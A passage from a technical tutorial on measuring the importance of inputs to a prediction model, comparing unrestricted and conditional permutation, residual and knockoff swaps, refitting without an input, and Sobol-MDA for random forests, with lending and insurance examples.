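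In the Shapley calculation for the coin example, keeping to records that can occur gives false credit. With a measure based on loss, it hides a real dependence instead. If we swap x2 only between records with the same x1, the model's reliance on x2 is 1, as it should be, since the model uses only x1. But records that agree on x2 also agree on x1, so swapping x1 only between records with the same x2 changes nothing, and the model's reliance on x1 is 1 too.

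*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replies to the defenders that changing one thing in the real world may change another. Someone who loses a job also loses income, so changing only the job field doesn't show what the formula would output after a real dismissal. This is a fair objection if the score is read as the effect of an event in an applicant's life, but Janzing and colleagues explicitly limit their claim to the algorithm's inputs and output.

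An explanation that is true to the model gives credit only to inputs the model uses, while one that is true to the data accounts for correlations between inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

The critics have also narrowed their position. Their 2019 preprint called the methods flawed whenever inputs are strongly dependent. In the revised version, Hooker and colleagues distinguish a model audit, which summarises one fitted model, from trying to learn about the true function behind the data, and they direct their criticism at the latter. In the two-input forest, for example, the high score for x2 correctly describes the forest, which does use x2, but is wrong as a statement about the outcome.

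Reyero Lobo and colleagues go further and treat extrapolation as a problem with the estimate rather than with the quantity being estimated. They prove that a useless input's score tends to zero as the sample grows, provided that swapping the input changes the fitted model's predictions less and less. The forests grown on 200 records don't meet that condition. Treating extrapolation this way works for records that are only rare, since enough data will eventually show their outcomes, but not for pregnant men, because no amount of data can give them an average outcome.

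So the choice depends on the purpose. Independent swaps suit questions about the formula itself, especially when one input can go wrong while the others stay right, as with a typing error, a broken sensor or a bug that scrambles a column. An applicant who overstates their income also leaves the other fields alone, and the formula then has to handle the odd combination for real. (A lender worried about this should test plausible overstatements, as random incomes are a crude imitation of fraud.)

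Independent swaps don't suit questions about which measurements are worth collecting or what the outcome depends on. They are also a poor basis for comparing two suppliers' models, because a supplier could change the score, for example by supplying Tree B, without changing any prediction a customer will receive.

### Checks before trusting a score

An easy check is to predict X1 from X2 on held-out records. If no model using X2 predicts X1 better than X1's average, or its most common category, there may be little to worry about. In the linear example, X2 explains 81% of the variance of X1, which is a clear warning. But a low percentage doesn't rule out impossible records. Sex explains only about 5% of the variance in pregnancy among the insurer's customers, yet half of the swapped records that show a pregnancy belong to men.

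For inputs with few categories, it is better to list the combinations in the training data and count the swapped records that match none of them. For numerical inputs, the analyst can measure how far each swapped record is from the data. Ordinary distance is unsuitable because it ignores correlation. Janzing and colleagues use a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which takes it into account:

distance = √[ (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′) / k ]

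Here x and x′ are two records, k is the number of inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the linear example, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances from it are 0.73 and 3.16.

1. For each held-out record, find the distance to the nearest training record, and note the value that 99% of these distances fall below.
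2. Find the same distance for each swapped record.
3. Report the share of swapped records above that value, and how much of the rise in loss comes from them.

The share of the rise that comes from unusual records shows how much of the score depends on predictions that cannot be checked against the data. A large share doesn't prove that the score is wrong. In the linear example, most of the rise came from unusual records, and the reliance of 3 was still correct.

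Another warning sign is a prediction outside the range of observed outcomes, such as a negative number of doctor's visits, but this check misses many cases. A regression forest averages training outcomes, so it can never predict outside their range, however badly it extrapolates. The linear model can, but when its inputs are positively correlated, swapping makes its predictions less extreme, reducing their variance from 3.8 to 2. With a correlation of −0.9, swapping raises the variance from 0.2 to 2, so the check is much more likely to work.

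An analyst who can retrain the model can do better by fitting it several times on resampled data and comparing how much the fitted models' predictions differ on real and swapped records. If they differ much more on the swapped records, chance in training determines part of the score, as it did for the 100 neural networks. Agreement is less informative, because the fitted models could all make the same mistake, as the forests did in the two-input example.

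The analyst can look for this problem by plotting how the prediction for a single record changes as X1 varies and the other inputs stay fixed. Hooker and Mentch make the line solid only where the value of X1 is plausible given the record's other inputs. If the line is nearly flat where it is solid and steep elsewhere, the model's reliance on X1 comes mostly from records that will rarely or never occur.

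## Swapping an input only between similar records

If the insurer swaps pregnancy status only between customers of the same sex, no pregnant men appear. Fisher and colleagues turn this idea into a general measure, conditional model reliance (CMR), which exchanges X1 only between records with the same X2. As before, a and b are independent records, but now they must match on X2:

e_cond = E[ L(Yᵇ, f(X1ᵃ, X2ᵇ)) | X2ᵃ = X2ᵇ ], averaged over the population's values of X2

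CMR = e_cond / e_orig

The swapped records have the distribution p(x2) × p(x1 | x2) × p(y | x2). The product of the first two factors is the joint distribution of the inputs, so every combination of inputs is as common after the swap as before. The swap removes only the link between X1 and the outcome among records with the same X2. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth. If people swap wealth only with others of the same age, the wealth value each person receives still reflects their age but is otherwise unrelated to them.

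The two insurance trees had different unrestricted scores, but swapping pregnancy status only within each sex raises the loss of both by 5.76. The scores now match because predictions for pregnant men no longer count.

### The linear example again

In the linear example, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, X1 has a variance of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 among records with the same X2. The error on a swapped record is still X1ᵇ − X1ᵃ + ε, so

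e_cond = 1 + 2(1 − 0.81) = 1.38

The original loss is 1, so CMR is 1.38, compared with an unrestricted reliance of 3. If the inputs were independent, both would be 3.

For any linear model under squared error, the difference form becomes

e_cond − e_orig = 2β1 × E[Cov(Y, X1 | X2)]

The weight on X2 no longer affects how much the swap increases the error, because both records have the same X2. The model x1 + 2.5x2 had an unrestricted reliance on X1 of 0.78 only because its weight on X2 was wrong. Its CMR is 3.63/3.25, or 1.12.

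### Inputs that duplicate each other

With the two coins that always land the same way, conditional swapping gave a reliance of 1 on the only input the model used. CMR is exactly 1 whenever the remaining inputs determine X1, however the model uses X1. This happens, for example, when the lender's file contains both annual and monthly income.

Near-duplicates have almost the same effect. With a correlation of 0.99 in the linear example, the conditional difference is 0.04, while the unrestricted difference is still 2. An auditor can't use a CMR of 1 as evidence that a formula ignores a forbidden input, because the lender could produce that result by adding a redundant column to the file.

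*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that conditional swapping can substantially underestimate importance when inputs are highly correlated. This is an underestimate only if the analyst wants to credit an input for information it shares with others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, so a measure of what each adds should discount both. They assume there are no exact duplicates and suggest filtering out any that exist first.

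Another remedy is to swap overlapping inputs as a group. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a conditional score that measures how far a single prediction moves when plausible values replace an input. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the daytime score for temperature, humidity and season together was well above the sum of their separate scores. Most of the gap came from temperature and season, each of which limits the plausible values of the other.

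### Weighting the pairs

Fisher and colleagues propose three ways to estimate e_cond. The first keeps all n(n − 1) pairs but weights each by how plausible its combination of inputs is.

1. Give record j the X1 of record i and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the loss by the weight P(X1 = x1 | X2 = x2) / P(X1 = x1), where x1 comes from record i and x2 from record j.
3. Average over all pairs.

For the insurer, where a tenth of women and a twentieth of all customers are pregnant, the weights are as follows.

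| Borrowed status | Record belongs to a woman | Record belongs to a man |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 2 | 0 |
| Not pregnant | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. This is feasible for a few categories but hard for numerical inputs or many inputs at once. Strong correlation also wastes most of the data. In the linear example, the 42% of pairs whose inputs are more than 1.15 apart share only 1% of the weight.

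### Matching exactly

The second estimator doesn't need the distribution of X1 given X2.

1. Keep only the pairs that have the same X2.
2. Swap X1 within each pair and compute the loss.
3. Divide each loss by the population share of records with that X2.
4. Add up the results and divide by n(n − 1).

The third step corrects for group size. Suppose X2 is employment status, and a file of 1,000 applicants contains 900 employees and 100 self-employed people. The self-employed are 10% of applicants but supply 1.2% of the matched pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Dividing each pair's contribution by its group's share of applicants restores the weight of the self-employed to about 10%. The analyst can estimate these shares from the file.

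Matching fails when few records share the same values of X2. If X2 contains ten independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, about 38% of 1,000 applicants match no other applicant. With 20 such inputs, almost nobody has a match, and a continuous input rules out exact matches.

One compromise is to swap X1 between records whose X2 values fall in the same range, but X1 and X2 remain correlated within each range. For the true function in the linear example, the difference depends on how the ranges of X2 are chosen.

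| Swap X1 between records in the same | Difference |
|---|---|
| Population (no grouping) | 2 |
| Half of the distribution of X2 | 0.97 |
| Tenth of the distribution of X2 | 0.45 |
| Exact value of X2 | 0.38 |

### Swapping residuals

The third estimator works with continuous inputs and needs no matches.

1. Fit a regression that predicts X1 from X2.
2. For each record, compute the residual, which is the actual X1 minus the predicted one.
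3. Give record j its own predicted X1 plus the residual of record i, and compute the loss.
4. Average over all pairs.

The two applicants from the original definition earn 52,000 and 18,000. If the regression predicts 45,000 for the first and 20,000 for the second, the first applicant's residual is 7,000. Adding that residual to the second applicant's prediction gives the second applicant an income of 27,000, instead of the 52,000 from the original swap.

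This works if the residuals are independent of X2, so that a residual from one record is equally plausible in any other. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls this assumption restrictive in general, but it holds for jointly normal inputs, including those in the linear example.

Residual swapping can fail if the spread of X1 depends on X2. Wang and colleagues simulated an input X1 with mean 0 and variance X2², where X2 is standard normal. Residual swapping gives every record the same average spread, which is too wide where X2 is near 0 and too narrow where it is large. These errors cancel in the population average for the model f = x1, but not if the conditional mean of the outcome is x1x2. In that case, the true conditional difference is 6, but residual swapping gives 4.

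Swapping residuals also fails for categorical inputs. If a regression predicts a pregnancy value of 0.1 for every woman and 0 for every man, a man who gets a pregnant woman's residual ends up with a value of 0.9. The analyst can instead estimate the probability of each category, for example with a logistic regression, and draw from those probabilities.

### An earlier version for random forests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues had already restricted the shuffle to similar records in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), using the forest's splits to decide which records count as similar.

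1. In each tree, find the cutpoints of the inputs to condition on.
2. Extend every cutpoint across the whole input space, which divides it into a grid.
3. Shuffle X1 among the out-of-bag records within each cell of the grid.
4. Compute the loss of accuracy, and average it over the trees.

They tested it on 12 simulated inputs, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Ordinary shuffling greatly exaggerated the importance of the correlated inputs. With the grid, two correlated inputs scored almost the same as two independent ones with equally large coefficients, which Strobl and colleagues considered the right pattern.

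However, that result is wrong as an estimate of CMR. For the true function, the conditional difference for each of the two correlated inputs is about an eighth of the difference for the independent ones, because the other three correlated inputs supply most of the same information. Fisher and colleagues note that the 2008 paper doesn't define what the procedure estimates, which leaves no way to tell which pattern is correct.

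The result also depends on the threshold for choosing which inputs to condition on. Strobl and colleagues conditioned only on inputs whose correlation with X1 was at least 0.2. *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, a 2020 paper by Debeer and Strobl, treats such a threshold as adjustable, with lower values making the shuffle condition on more inputs and the score more conditional.

### Residuals that leave the data

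Rudin, who helped define model reliance, also co-wrote the April 2026 paper in which Borgonovo and colleagues call unrestricted permutation "flawed". They class the residual version of CMR as a method that extrapolates.

Their example has two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, with a Gaussian copula correlation of 0.95. For a record with an x2 of 0.98, the predicted x1 is about 0.97, and the actual value can't be much higher. For a record in the middle of the range, x1 can exceed its prediction by more, and a residual of 0.15 is ordinary. Adding that residual to the first record's prediction gives an x1 of 1.12, which is impossible because x1 can't exceed 1.

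To prevent this, they swap residuals on a different scale. They call the method GCMR, for Gaussian transformation and conditional model reliance.

1. Replace every value of every input with its normal score, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Regress the scores of X1 on the scores of the other inputs.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert each new score back to the value of X1 at the same percentile in the data.

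In the example, the record with x2 at 0.98 has a predicted score of 1.95 for x1. Adding the residual from the middle of the range, which is 0.39 on this scale, gives 2.34, or the 99th percentile. The new x1 is therefore 0.99 instead of 1.12.

Step 4 keeps each input within its observed range but doesn't guarantee that the combination of inputs is possible. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records have the same distribution as the original ones if the inputs follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that the normal scores of all the inputs are jointly normal.

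The assumption fails badly if the two inputs are the coordinates of points on a circle. For any x2, the two possible values of x1 are equally far above and below zero, so the regression predicts zero everywhere. Each residual then equals x1 itself, so the method shuffles x1 without restriction and puts most of the new points off the circle. Wang and colleagues, including Borgonovo and Rudin, also list GCMR among the methods that miss changes in spread. In their simulation of such a case, GCMR's scores for single records were even less accurate than those from unrestricted swapping, although it did very well with correlated normal inputs.

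### The knockoff variant

Borgonovo and colleagues' second method, GKnock, also uses normal scores but replaces the residual step with knockoffs. These are artificial copies of the inputs, made without using the outcome, that preserve how the inputs relate to one another. Exchanging any set of inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and copies unchanged, which is a stricter requirement than drawing a plausible X1 for a given X2. Like GCMR, GKnock has a guarantee under a Gaussian copula, where it produces valid knockoffs.

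The knockoff condition does not guarantee that both methods estimate the same quantity, although Borgonovo and colleagues state that they do. An exact copy of the data satisfies the condition, and replacing an input with an exact copy changes no predictions. The score therefore depends on how closely the knockoffs follow the original values.

A third proposal moves X1 only to the ends of a short interval around its actual value. Its scores depend on the analyst's choice of intervals and were far from the correct values in the test below.

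### The two sets of experiments

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input simulation of Hooker and Mentch, in which x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The correct conditional difference for these two inputs is about 0.03, compared with 0.17 when they are independent. They therefore rank below x7, although their coefficients are twice as large. Over 50 repetitions, GCMR and GKnock came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks. The results for random forests varied more, but the forests also predicted less accurately, with an R² of 0.85 against 0.99.

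The second experiment used the Boston housing data, which has 506 records and 13 inputs for predicting house values. One of the models was a linear regression with interactions between every pair of inputs. Its most important input under unrestricted shuffling was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with a difference of about 220. This fell to 0.72 with GCMR and to 54 with GKnock. With GCMR, the difference for the crime rate also fell, from about 95 to 0.65, and the property tax rate and access to highways ranked highest.

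The outcome has a variance of 84.3, so with an increase of 220, the shuffled model was far worse than always predicting the average. Products of inputs can become extreme when unusual values of different inputs are multiplied together. A related method that also mixes inputs freely led the model to predict −1000 for a house with a market value of 8.8.

CMR also removes credit for information the input shares with the others, so a fall in the score doesn't prove extrapolation. In the linear example, the difference falls from 2 to 0.38 even though the model's predictions are correct everywhere. But in an additive linear model, a fall from 220 to 0.72 would require the other inputs to explain 99.7% of the variation in ZN. This and the extreme predictions make extrapolation the likelier explanation for most of the fall. The gap between 0.72 and 54 shows how much the result can depend on how replacements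 are drawn.

Scores for the random forest, which can't predict outside the range of its training outcomes, changed much less. Its top inputs were the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe the effect on a neural network as low, but the network's unrestricted score for access to highways was about four times its GCMR score.

### Testing whether an input adds anything

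The usual normal interval for the conditional difference doesn't work for testing whether X1 contains any information about the outcome that X2 does not. If it contains none, a good model's predictions barely depend on X1, so the estimated difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, offer a test that avoids the standard error.

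1. For each record in a test set, compute the loss with the actual X1.
2. Draw a new X1 from its estimated distribution given X2, and compute the loss again.
3. Compare the two losses across records with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which also takes into account the size of the changes.

If X1 adds nothing, the actual value and the new one are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to give the smaller loss. Suppose the losses differ in 1,000 records, and the actual value gives the smaller loss in 540 of them. If X1 added nothing, a count of 540 or more would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

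The test is exact if the analyst knows the distribution of X1 given X2. If the analyst has to estimate it, the risk of a false positive can exceed the chosen level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. For example, if the level is 5% and the distance is 0.03, the risk is at most 8%.

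They also prove that the conditional difference for a useless input tends to zero if either the prediction model learns to ignore the input or the estimated distribution of X1 is accurate. In an experiment on breast cancer data, they added an artificial useless input and varied its correlation with the real ones. The Wilcoxon version found real inputs while controlling false positives, whereas tests that only widened the normal interval found nothing.

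This approach still needs records the model was not trained on, because overfitting makes the loss with the actual X1 too low. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing the actual value with two artificial versions of X1, one from a regression on X2 and the other from a regression on X2 and the outcome. If X1 adds nothing, the outcome doesn't help predict it, and the two versions have the same distribution whatever the model has learned. If X1 adds something, the second version should be closer to the actual value and give smaller losses.

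The method can also select a set of inputs while limiting the expected share of false discoveries among them. Both guarantees hold in samples of any size, but only if the two regression functions are known. When the regressions are estimated, the supporting results are approximate.

### The second model

Unless exact matches are plentiful, conditional reliance requires a model of X1 given X2, and a separate one for each input the analyst wants to assess. Hooker and colleagues warn in their paper's subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

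Errors in the second model, which predicts X1 from X2, affect the score. In the linear example, the correct regression predicts X1 as 0.9 times X2, and residual swapping gives a difference of 0.38. With a slope of 0.5 the difference is 0.70, and with a slope of 0 it is 2, the same as for the unrestricted swap. A poor second model therefore leaves in some of the correlation that the analyst wanted to remove.

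Overfitting has the opposite effect and makes the score too low. If the analyst fits a regression with 39 other inputs to 50 records, the residuals on those records have only about a fifth of the variance they should have, so the borrowed values stay too close to the actual ones. Fitting the regression on separate records avoids this.

These records don't need outcomes, so the lender can include recent applicants whose loans are not yet due. The inputs may also be related to each other more simply than to the outcome. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* found that errors in the estimated distribution of X1 were not the limiting factor in practice. But that depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found large differences between methods when the spread varied or the inputs interacted.

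Burk and colleagues offer several methods in xplainfi. The Gaussian method is fast but handles only continuous inputs and assumes they are jointly normal. Conditional inference trees also handle categorical inputs. Adversarial random forests, which learn the joint distribution of all the inputs, are more flexible but slower. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of these forests fell sharply when they added up to 20 irrelevant inputs, while a method that estimated the distribution of X1 given X2 directly was much more stable. An analyst can run two of these methods on the same fitted model, and a gap between the two scores as wide as the one for ZN would show that the score depends heavily on the second model.

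## Choosing between a model's reliance and an input's importance in the population

In the linear example, where the outcome is X1 + X2 + ε and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, swapping X1 freely raises the loss by 2. Swapping it only between records with the same X2 raises the loss by 0.38, and retraining the model without X1 raises it by 0.19. A lender could report any of these as the importance of income, so it has to decide what the figure should describe.

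### Three targets

Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets: a fitted model, a training procedure and the population's best predictor.

Model reliance describes a fitted model. It supports claims such as "scrambling the income field would double this formula's error rate". The claim applies only to that formula, so a lender that retrains its model next month needs a new estimate.

A training procedure specifies how to fit a model, such as by growing 500 trees on data from 1,000 past applicants. Each new sample produces a different model, so the analyst trains several models on resampled data and averages their reliance on the input. The average describes how much such models typically rely on it, including models the lender hasn't trained yet. It depends on the sample size as well as the other details of the procedure.

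The best predictor, which under squared error is the conditional mean function, is a property of the population. It therefore supports claims about the applicants themselves, such as "income helps predict repayment even when we know debt and job history". Nobody knows this function, so analysts approximate it with the strongest model they can build, for example by trying many types of model and combining them. Burk and colleagues note that in practice this is very similar to studying a training procedure, but usually takes more computation.

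### Retraining without the input

To find the refit importance of an input X1, an analyst trains one model with all the inputs and another without X1, then compares their losses on new records. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance, because both models use the same training algorithm. It often appears in software as LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

In the linear example, X1 averages 0.9X2 for a given X2, so the best model without X1 predicts 1.9X2. Its error is X1 − 0.9X2 + ε. The term X1 − 0.9X2 has variance 0.19 and the noise ε has variance 1, so the loss is 1.19.

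The increase of 0.19 measures how well X2 can replace X1 once training has raised X2's weight from 1 to 1.9. It isn't either model's reliance on X1, which is 3 for x1 + x2 and 1 for 1.9x2.

A lender that stops asking about income but keeps its old formula may do worse than one that retrains. If it enters the average income for everyone, the loss rises to 2. If it instead enters the income that the other fields predict, 0.9X2, the formula x1 + x2 becomes 1.9x2 and the loss is 1.19. This matches retraining here because the formula is linear in X1.

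Two inputs can each have a small refit importance even if removing both raises the loss a lot. Dropping either X1 or X2 alone raises the loss by 0.19, but dropping both raises it from 1 to 4.8. This is another reason to retrain the model and recompute the importances after each removal.

For a training procedure, refit importance can be negative. The earlier least-squares model with 40 useless inputs and 50 records has an expected loss of 6.1 on new records. With 39 useless inputs, the expected loss would be 5.4, so the refit importance of the dropped input is −0.7. The negative value comes from fitting least squares to 50 records. The input carries no information in the population, and the fitted model's reliance on it is 1.

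### Importance of the best predictor

Williamson and colleagues removed the dependence on the training procedure by comparing the two best predictors in the population. As Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, restate it, the importance of X1 is

importance = (lowest expected loss using X2 alone) − (lowest expected loss using X1 and X2)

The importance of X1 in the population can't be negative, because a predictor given both inputs can ignore X1. Zhao and Williamson call this intrinsic importance. They class model reliance as extrinsic because it describes a fitted model.

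In the linear example, the importance is again 0.19, because x1 + x2 and 1.9x2 are the best predictors with and without X1.

The definition also works for other losses, such as the error rate. For the lender whose only input is income, the best rule that uses income is wrong for 25% of applicants, and the best rule without it is wrong for 35%, so income has an importance of 10 percentage points. Swapping incomes raises the error rate of the rule that uses income by 25 points.

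### Why retraining costs half as much as a conditional swap

Let m(X) be the mean outcome given all inputs X. Among records with the same X2, the best predictor without X1 is the average of m(X), so leaving out X1 raises the expected squared error by the variance of m(X) around that average.

A conditional swap costs twice that variance, because it replaces m(X) with an independent draw from the same distribution. Averaging over X2 gives

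increase from retraining = E[Var(m(X) | X2)]

increase from a conditional swap = 2E[Var(m(X) | X2)]

The first line is the total Sobol' index before dividing by the variance of Y. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this equality along with several others. (The opening line of their theorem has the variance of Y where it should have the variance of m(X). In the linear example that would give 1.19, because it includes the noise.)

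In the linear example, retraining without X1 loses the 0.19 of its variance that X2 can't account for. A conditional swap loses the same 0.19 and also adds 0.19 of irrelevant variance. An unrestricted swap removes X1's whole variance of 1 and replaces it with the same amount of irrelevant variance.

Averaging reduces the irrelevant part. If the analyst draws k conditional replacements for each record and averages the k predictions before computing the loss, the increase in loss is (1 + 1/k) × 0.19, which is 0.38 with one draw and 0.209 with ten.

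The factor of 2 requires squared error and the best predictor. With 0-1 loss, half the lender's increase of 25 points is 12.5, but the input's importance in the population is 10. A fixed model can be further off. The model 1.9x2 doesn't use X1, so swapping X1 conditionally doesn't change its loss. Half the increase is therefore 0, although X1's importance in the population is 0.19.

This partly settles a dispute over whether refitting and conditional swapping differ in interpretation. Molnar, quoted by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, says they do, because only refitting involves how training changes when an input is missing. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that both methods are usually used to estimate a property of the population, where their targets agree apart from the factor of 2. Molnar is right about fitted models, but the reply is correct for the best predictor.

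### What random forest packages estimate

Bénard and colleagues express the limits of random forests' permutation scores through the three parts into which they split the difference for the conditional mean:

- A, the importance of the best predictor (0.19 in the linear example)
- B, the variance of the prediction, with X2 fixed, as the borrowed X1 varies (1)
- C, the squared gap between the average predictions with real and with borrowed X1 (0.81)

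| Version | How it computes the error | Packages | Limit | Linear example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-Test | whole forest, test set | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | A + B + C | 2 |
| Breiman-Cutler | tree by tree, out-of-bag records | ranger, randomForestSRC; randomForest after rescaling | A + B + C | 2 |
| Ishwaran-Kogalur | whole forest, out-of-bag records | randomForestSRC | A + C | 1 |

B is missing from the last row because the borrowed values average out across the trees.

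If the inputs are independent, B equals A and C is zero, so the limits are 2A, 2A and A. If the conditional mean is additive, A + C equals B even when the inputs are correlated, and the limits are 2B, 2B and B. In both cases the versions differ only by a factor of 2, so they rank the inputs identically. If the inputs are correlated and also interact, neither simplification applies, and the rankings can differ.

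A suits an analyst who wants a small set of inputs that predicts well. An analyst who wants to give domain experts a list of everything that influences the outcome should keep both of two strongly correlated inputs. B is a reasonable guide for this purpose when the function is additive.

### Removing an input from a forest without retraining

Bénard and colleagues propose the Sobol-MDA, which uses an existing forest to estimate A divided by the variance of the outcome. MDA stands for "mean decrease accuracy", a common name for permutation importance in forests. The method ignores the forest's splits on X1 instead of shuffling X1's values.

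1. Send an out-of-bag record down a tree. At every split on X1, send it down both branches.
2. Do the same with the tree's training records. Each record can now reach several leaves.
3. Find the training records that share all the leaves the out-of-bag record reached, and average their outcomes. This average is the tree's prediction without X1.
4. Average these predictions over the trees that didn't train on the record.
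5. Compute the forest's loss with these predictions, subtract its ordinary out-of-bag loss, and divide by the variance of the outcome.

If no training record shares all the leaves, the method goes back up the tree until one does. It never creates a record by combining values from different records, so it avoids the extrapolation that swapping causes. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of inputs, whereas the time needed to retrain without each input in turn grows with the square of that number.

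In one test, the outcome is 1.5 × X1X2 plus noise when X3 is positive, and X4X5 plus noise when X3 is negative. The correlation is 0.9 between X1 and X2 and 0.6 between X4 and X5. Bénard and colleagues grew 300 trees on 3,000 records and repeated this ten times. The table gives shares of the outcome's variance, with the Breiman-Cutler scores halved to make them comparable.

| Input | True importance | Sobol-MDA | Retraining | Breiman-Cutler limit | Breiman-Cutler estimate |
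|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| X4 and X5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | about 0.10 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

X1 and X2 are the easiest inputs to do without, because each closely follows the other, yet they have the highest limits under shuffling. The estimates are far below those limits because the forest predicts badly where it has no training records. Sobol-MDA and retraining both rank the inputs correctly on average, although the retraining scores for the four weaker inputs have a standard deviation of 0.04, larger than the gap between the two pairs.

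A harder test has 200 inputs in five independent groups of 40. Within each group, every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.8, and only one input affects the outcome. With 1,000 records, Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant inputs highest in 90% of runs. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version did so in 33%, and the Breiman-Cutler version and retraining did so in none.

Shuffling estimates a suitable quantity here, since the function is additive and only the five relevant inputs have scores with nonzero limits. It failed because the sample was finite and the forest also relied on inputs closely related to the strongest one. The retraining method, by Williamson and colleagues, splits the data several times, and Bénard and colleagues attribute its noisy scores to the splitting.

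Sobol-MDA ranks inputs more reliably than it measures their importance. The true importance, calculated from the coefficients and correlations, is about 0.092 for the strongest input and 0.023 for each of the other four. In the run that Bénard and colleagues report, the scores were 0.035 for the strongest input and between 0.002 and 0.005 for the others.

### Estimating population importance by refitting

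Any estimate of population importance has to go through fitted models. For refitting under squared error, Zhao and Williamson give the exact error this introduces:

fitted importance − population importance = (excess loss of the model without X1) − (excess loss of the full model)

Excess loss is the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best predictor with the same inputs. If the reduced model in the linear example has an excess loss of 0.05 and the full model 0.02, the refit importance is 0.22 instead of the correct 0.19. Two poor models with the same excess loss would still give 0.19, so a correct importance doesn't prove that the models are good.

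Zhao and Williamson tested this with a yes-or-no outcome that depended on two of 60 inputs. They used a method that trains 500 models on random subsets of the records and inputs, then compares the average prediction of all the models with the average of those trained without X1. The population importance of X1 was 0.0710. The value for the fitted models was 0.0708 with logistic regression, which had the correct form, and 0.0571, about a fifth too low, with ordinary linear regression, which had the wrong form.

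Confidence intervals don't protect against this. Over 200 data sets of 1,000 records, the nominal 95% intervals contained the population value only 58.5% of the time with linear regression and at most 8% of the time with random forests. Williamson's method, which targets the population value directly, still reached only 57.5% with a forest.

Their theorem guarantees valid intervals for the population value if both models' typical prediction errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) and other conditions hold. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* objects that flexible models' errors rarely shrink that fast. With 20 inputs, a neural network's error may shrink no faster than n^(−1/22). Halving the error takes 16 times as many records at a rate of n^(−1/4), but about four million times as many at n^(−1/22).

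The paper's remedy is to average the predictions of several models and compute the refit importance of the combined model. If the predictions of B models have a correlation of ρ with one another, the error from chance variation in training is ρ + (1 − ρ)/B times what it is for a single model. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, 55% of that error remains. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the models share.

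Experiments on three standard test functions, with 20 inputs and 512 records each, supported this. Over 100 repetitions, combined neural networks gave more accurate refit importances than the average of the separate networks' scores.

The paper also reports models that predict body mass index from 50 blood proteins, using data on 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Ten models combined reached an R² of 0.62, while the separate models averaged 0.54. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass were clearly important in the combined model, but the error bars on their averaged scores largely overlapped zero. This is weaker evidence than the results on the test functions, because the true importances in such data are unknown.

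### When a fitted model's reliance is close to that of the best predictor

Zhao and Williamson's theorem compares models trained with and without an input, so it doesn't cover swapping. For swapping, let δ be the gap f − m between the fitted model and the conditional mean function, and let X′ be the inputs after an unrestricted swap. Expanding the squares gives

difference for f − difference for m = −2E[(m(X) − m(X′)) δ(X′)] + E[δ(X′)²] − E[δ(X)²]

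The first term is proportional to the gap rather than its square, so small prediction errors can matter. In the linear example, the model x1 + 0.95x2 has a loss of 1.0025, which is 0.25% above the minimum. Its reliance in difference form is 2.09 instead of 2, an error of 4.5%. Comparing the same model with 1.9x2 gives a refit importance of 0.1875 instead of 0.19, an error of 1.3%.

Most of the formula also involves δ(X′), the model's error on swapped records, which can't be measured on held-out data. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* therefore adopts a condition from Bénard and colleagues that the inputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a joint density between two positive constants everywhere. Every swapped record then lies where real records occur. For example, if the density is always between 0.1 and 2, the average of δ² on swapped records is at most 40 times its average on real ones.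 A model that converges to the conditional mean on real records must then also converge to it on swapped ones.

The condition is strict enough that the ten-input simulation by Hooker and Mentch violates it, because with a copula correlation of 0.9 the density of x1 and x2 falls to zero in two corners of the square. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, since the linear models in that simulation still gave the right ranking.

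Combining models improves the accuracy of importance scores much less with swapping than with refitting. In the paper's repeat experiments with permutation importance, the combined models again predicted much better, but their scores were barely more accurate. This is because averaging several models' predictions also averages their gaps, so the first term of the formula is the same as if we had averaged the models' separate scores.

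### Matching the measure to the decision

An auditor needs the reliance of the deployed formula, errors included, and retraining would replace that formula with another one.

A lender deciding whether to stop collecting an input will normally retrain its model without that input, using its own procedure and amount of data. Refit importance measured under those conditions directly estimates how much accuracy the lender would lose. The lender can then weigh that loss against the cost of collecting the input.

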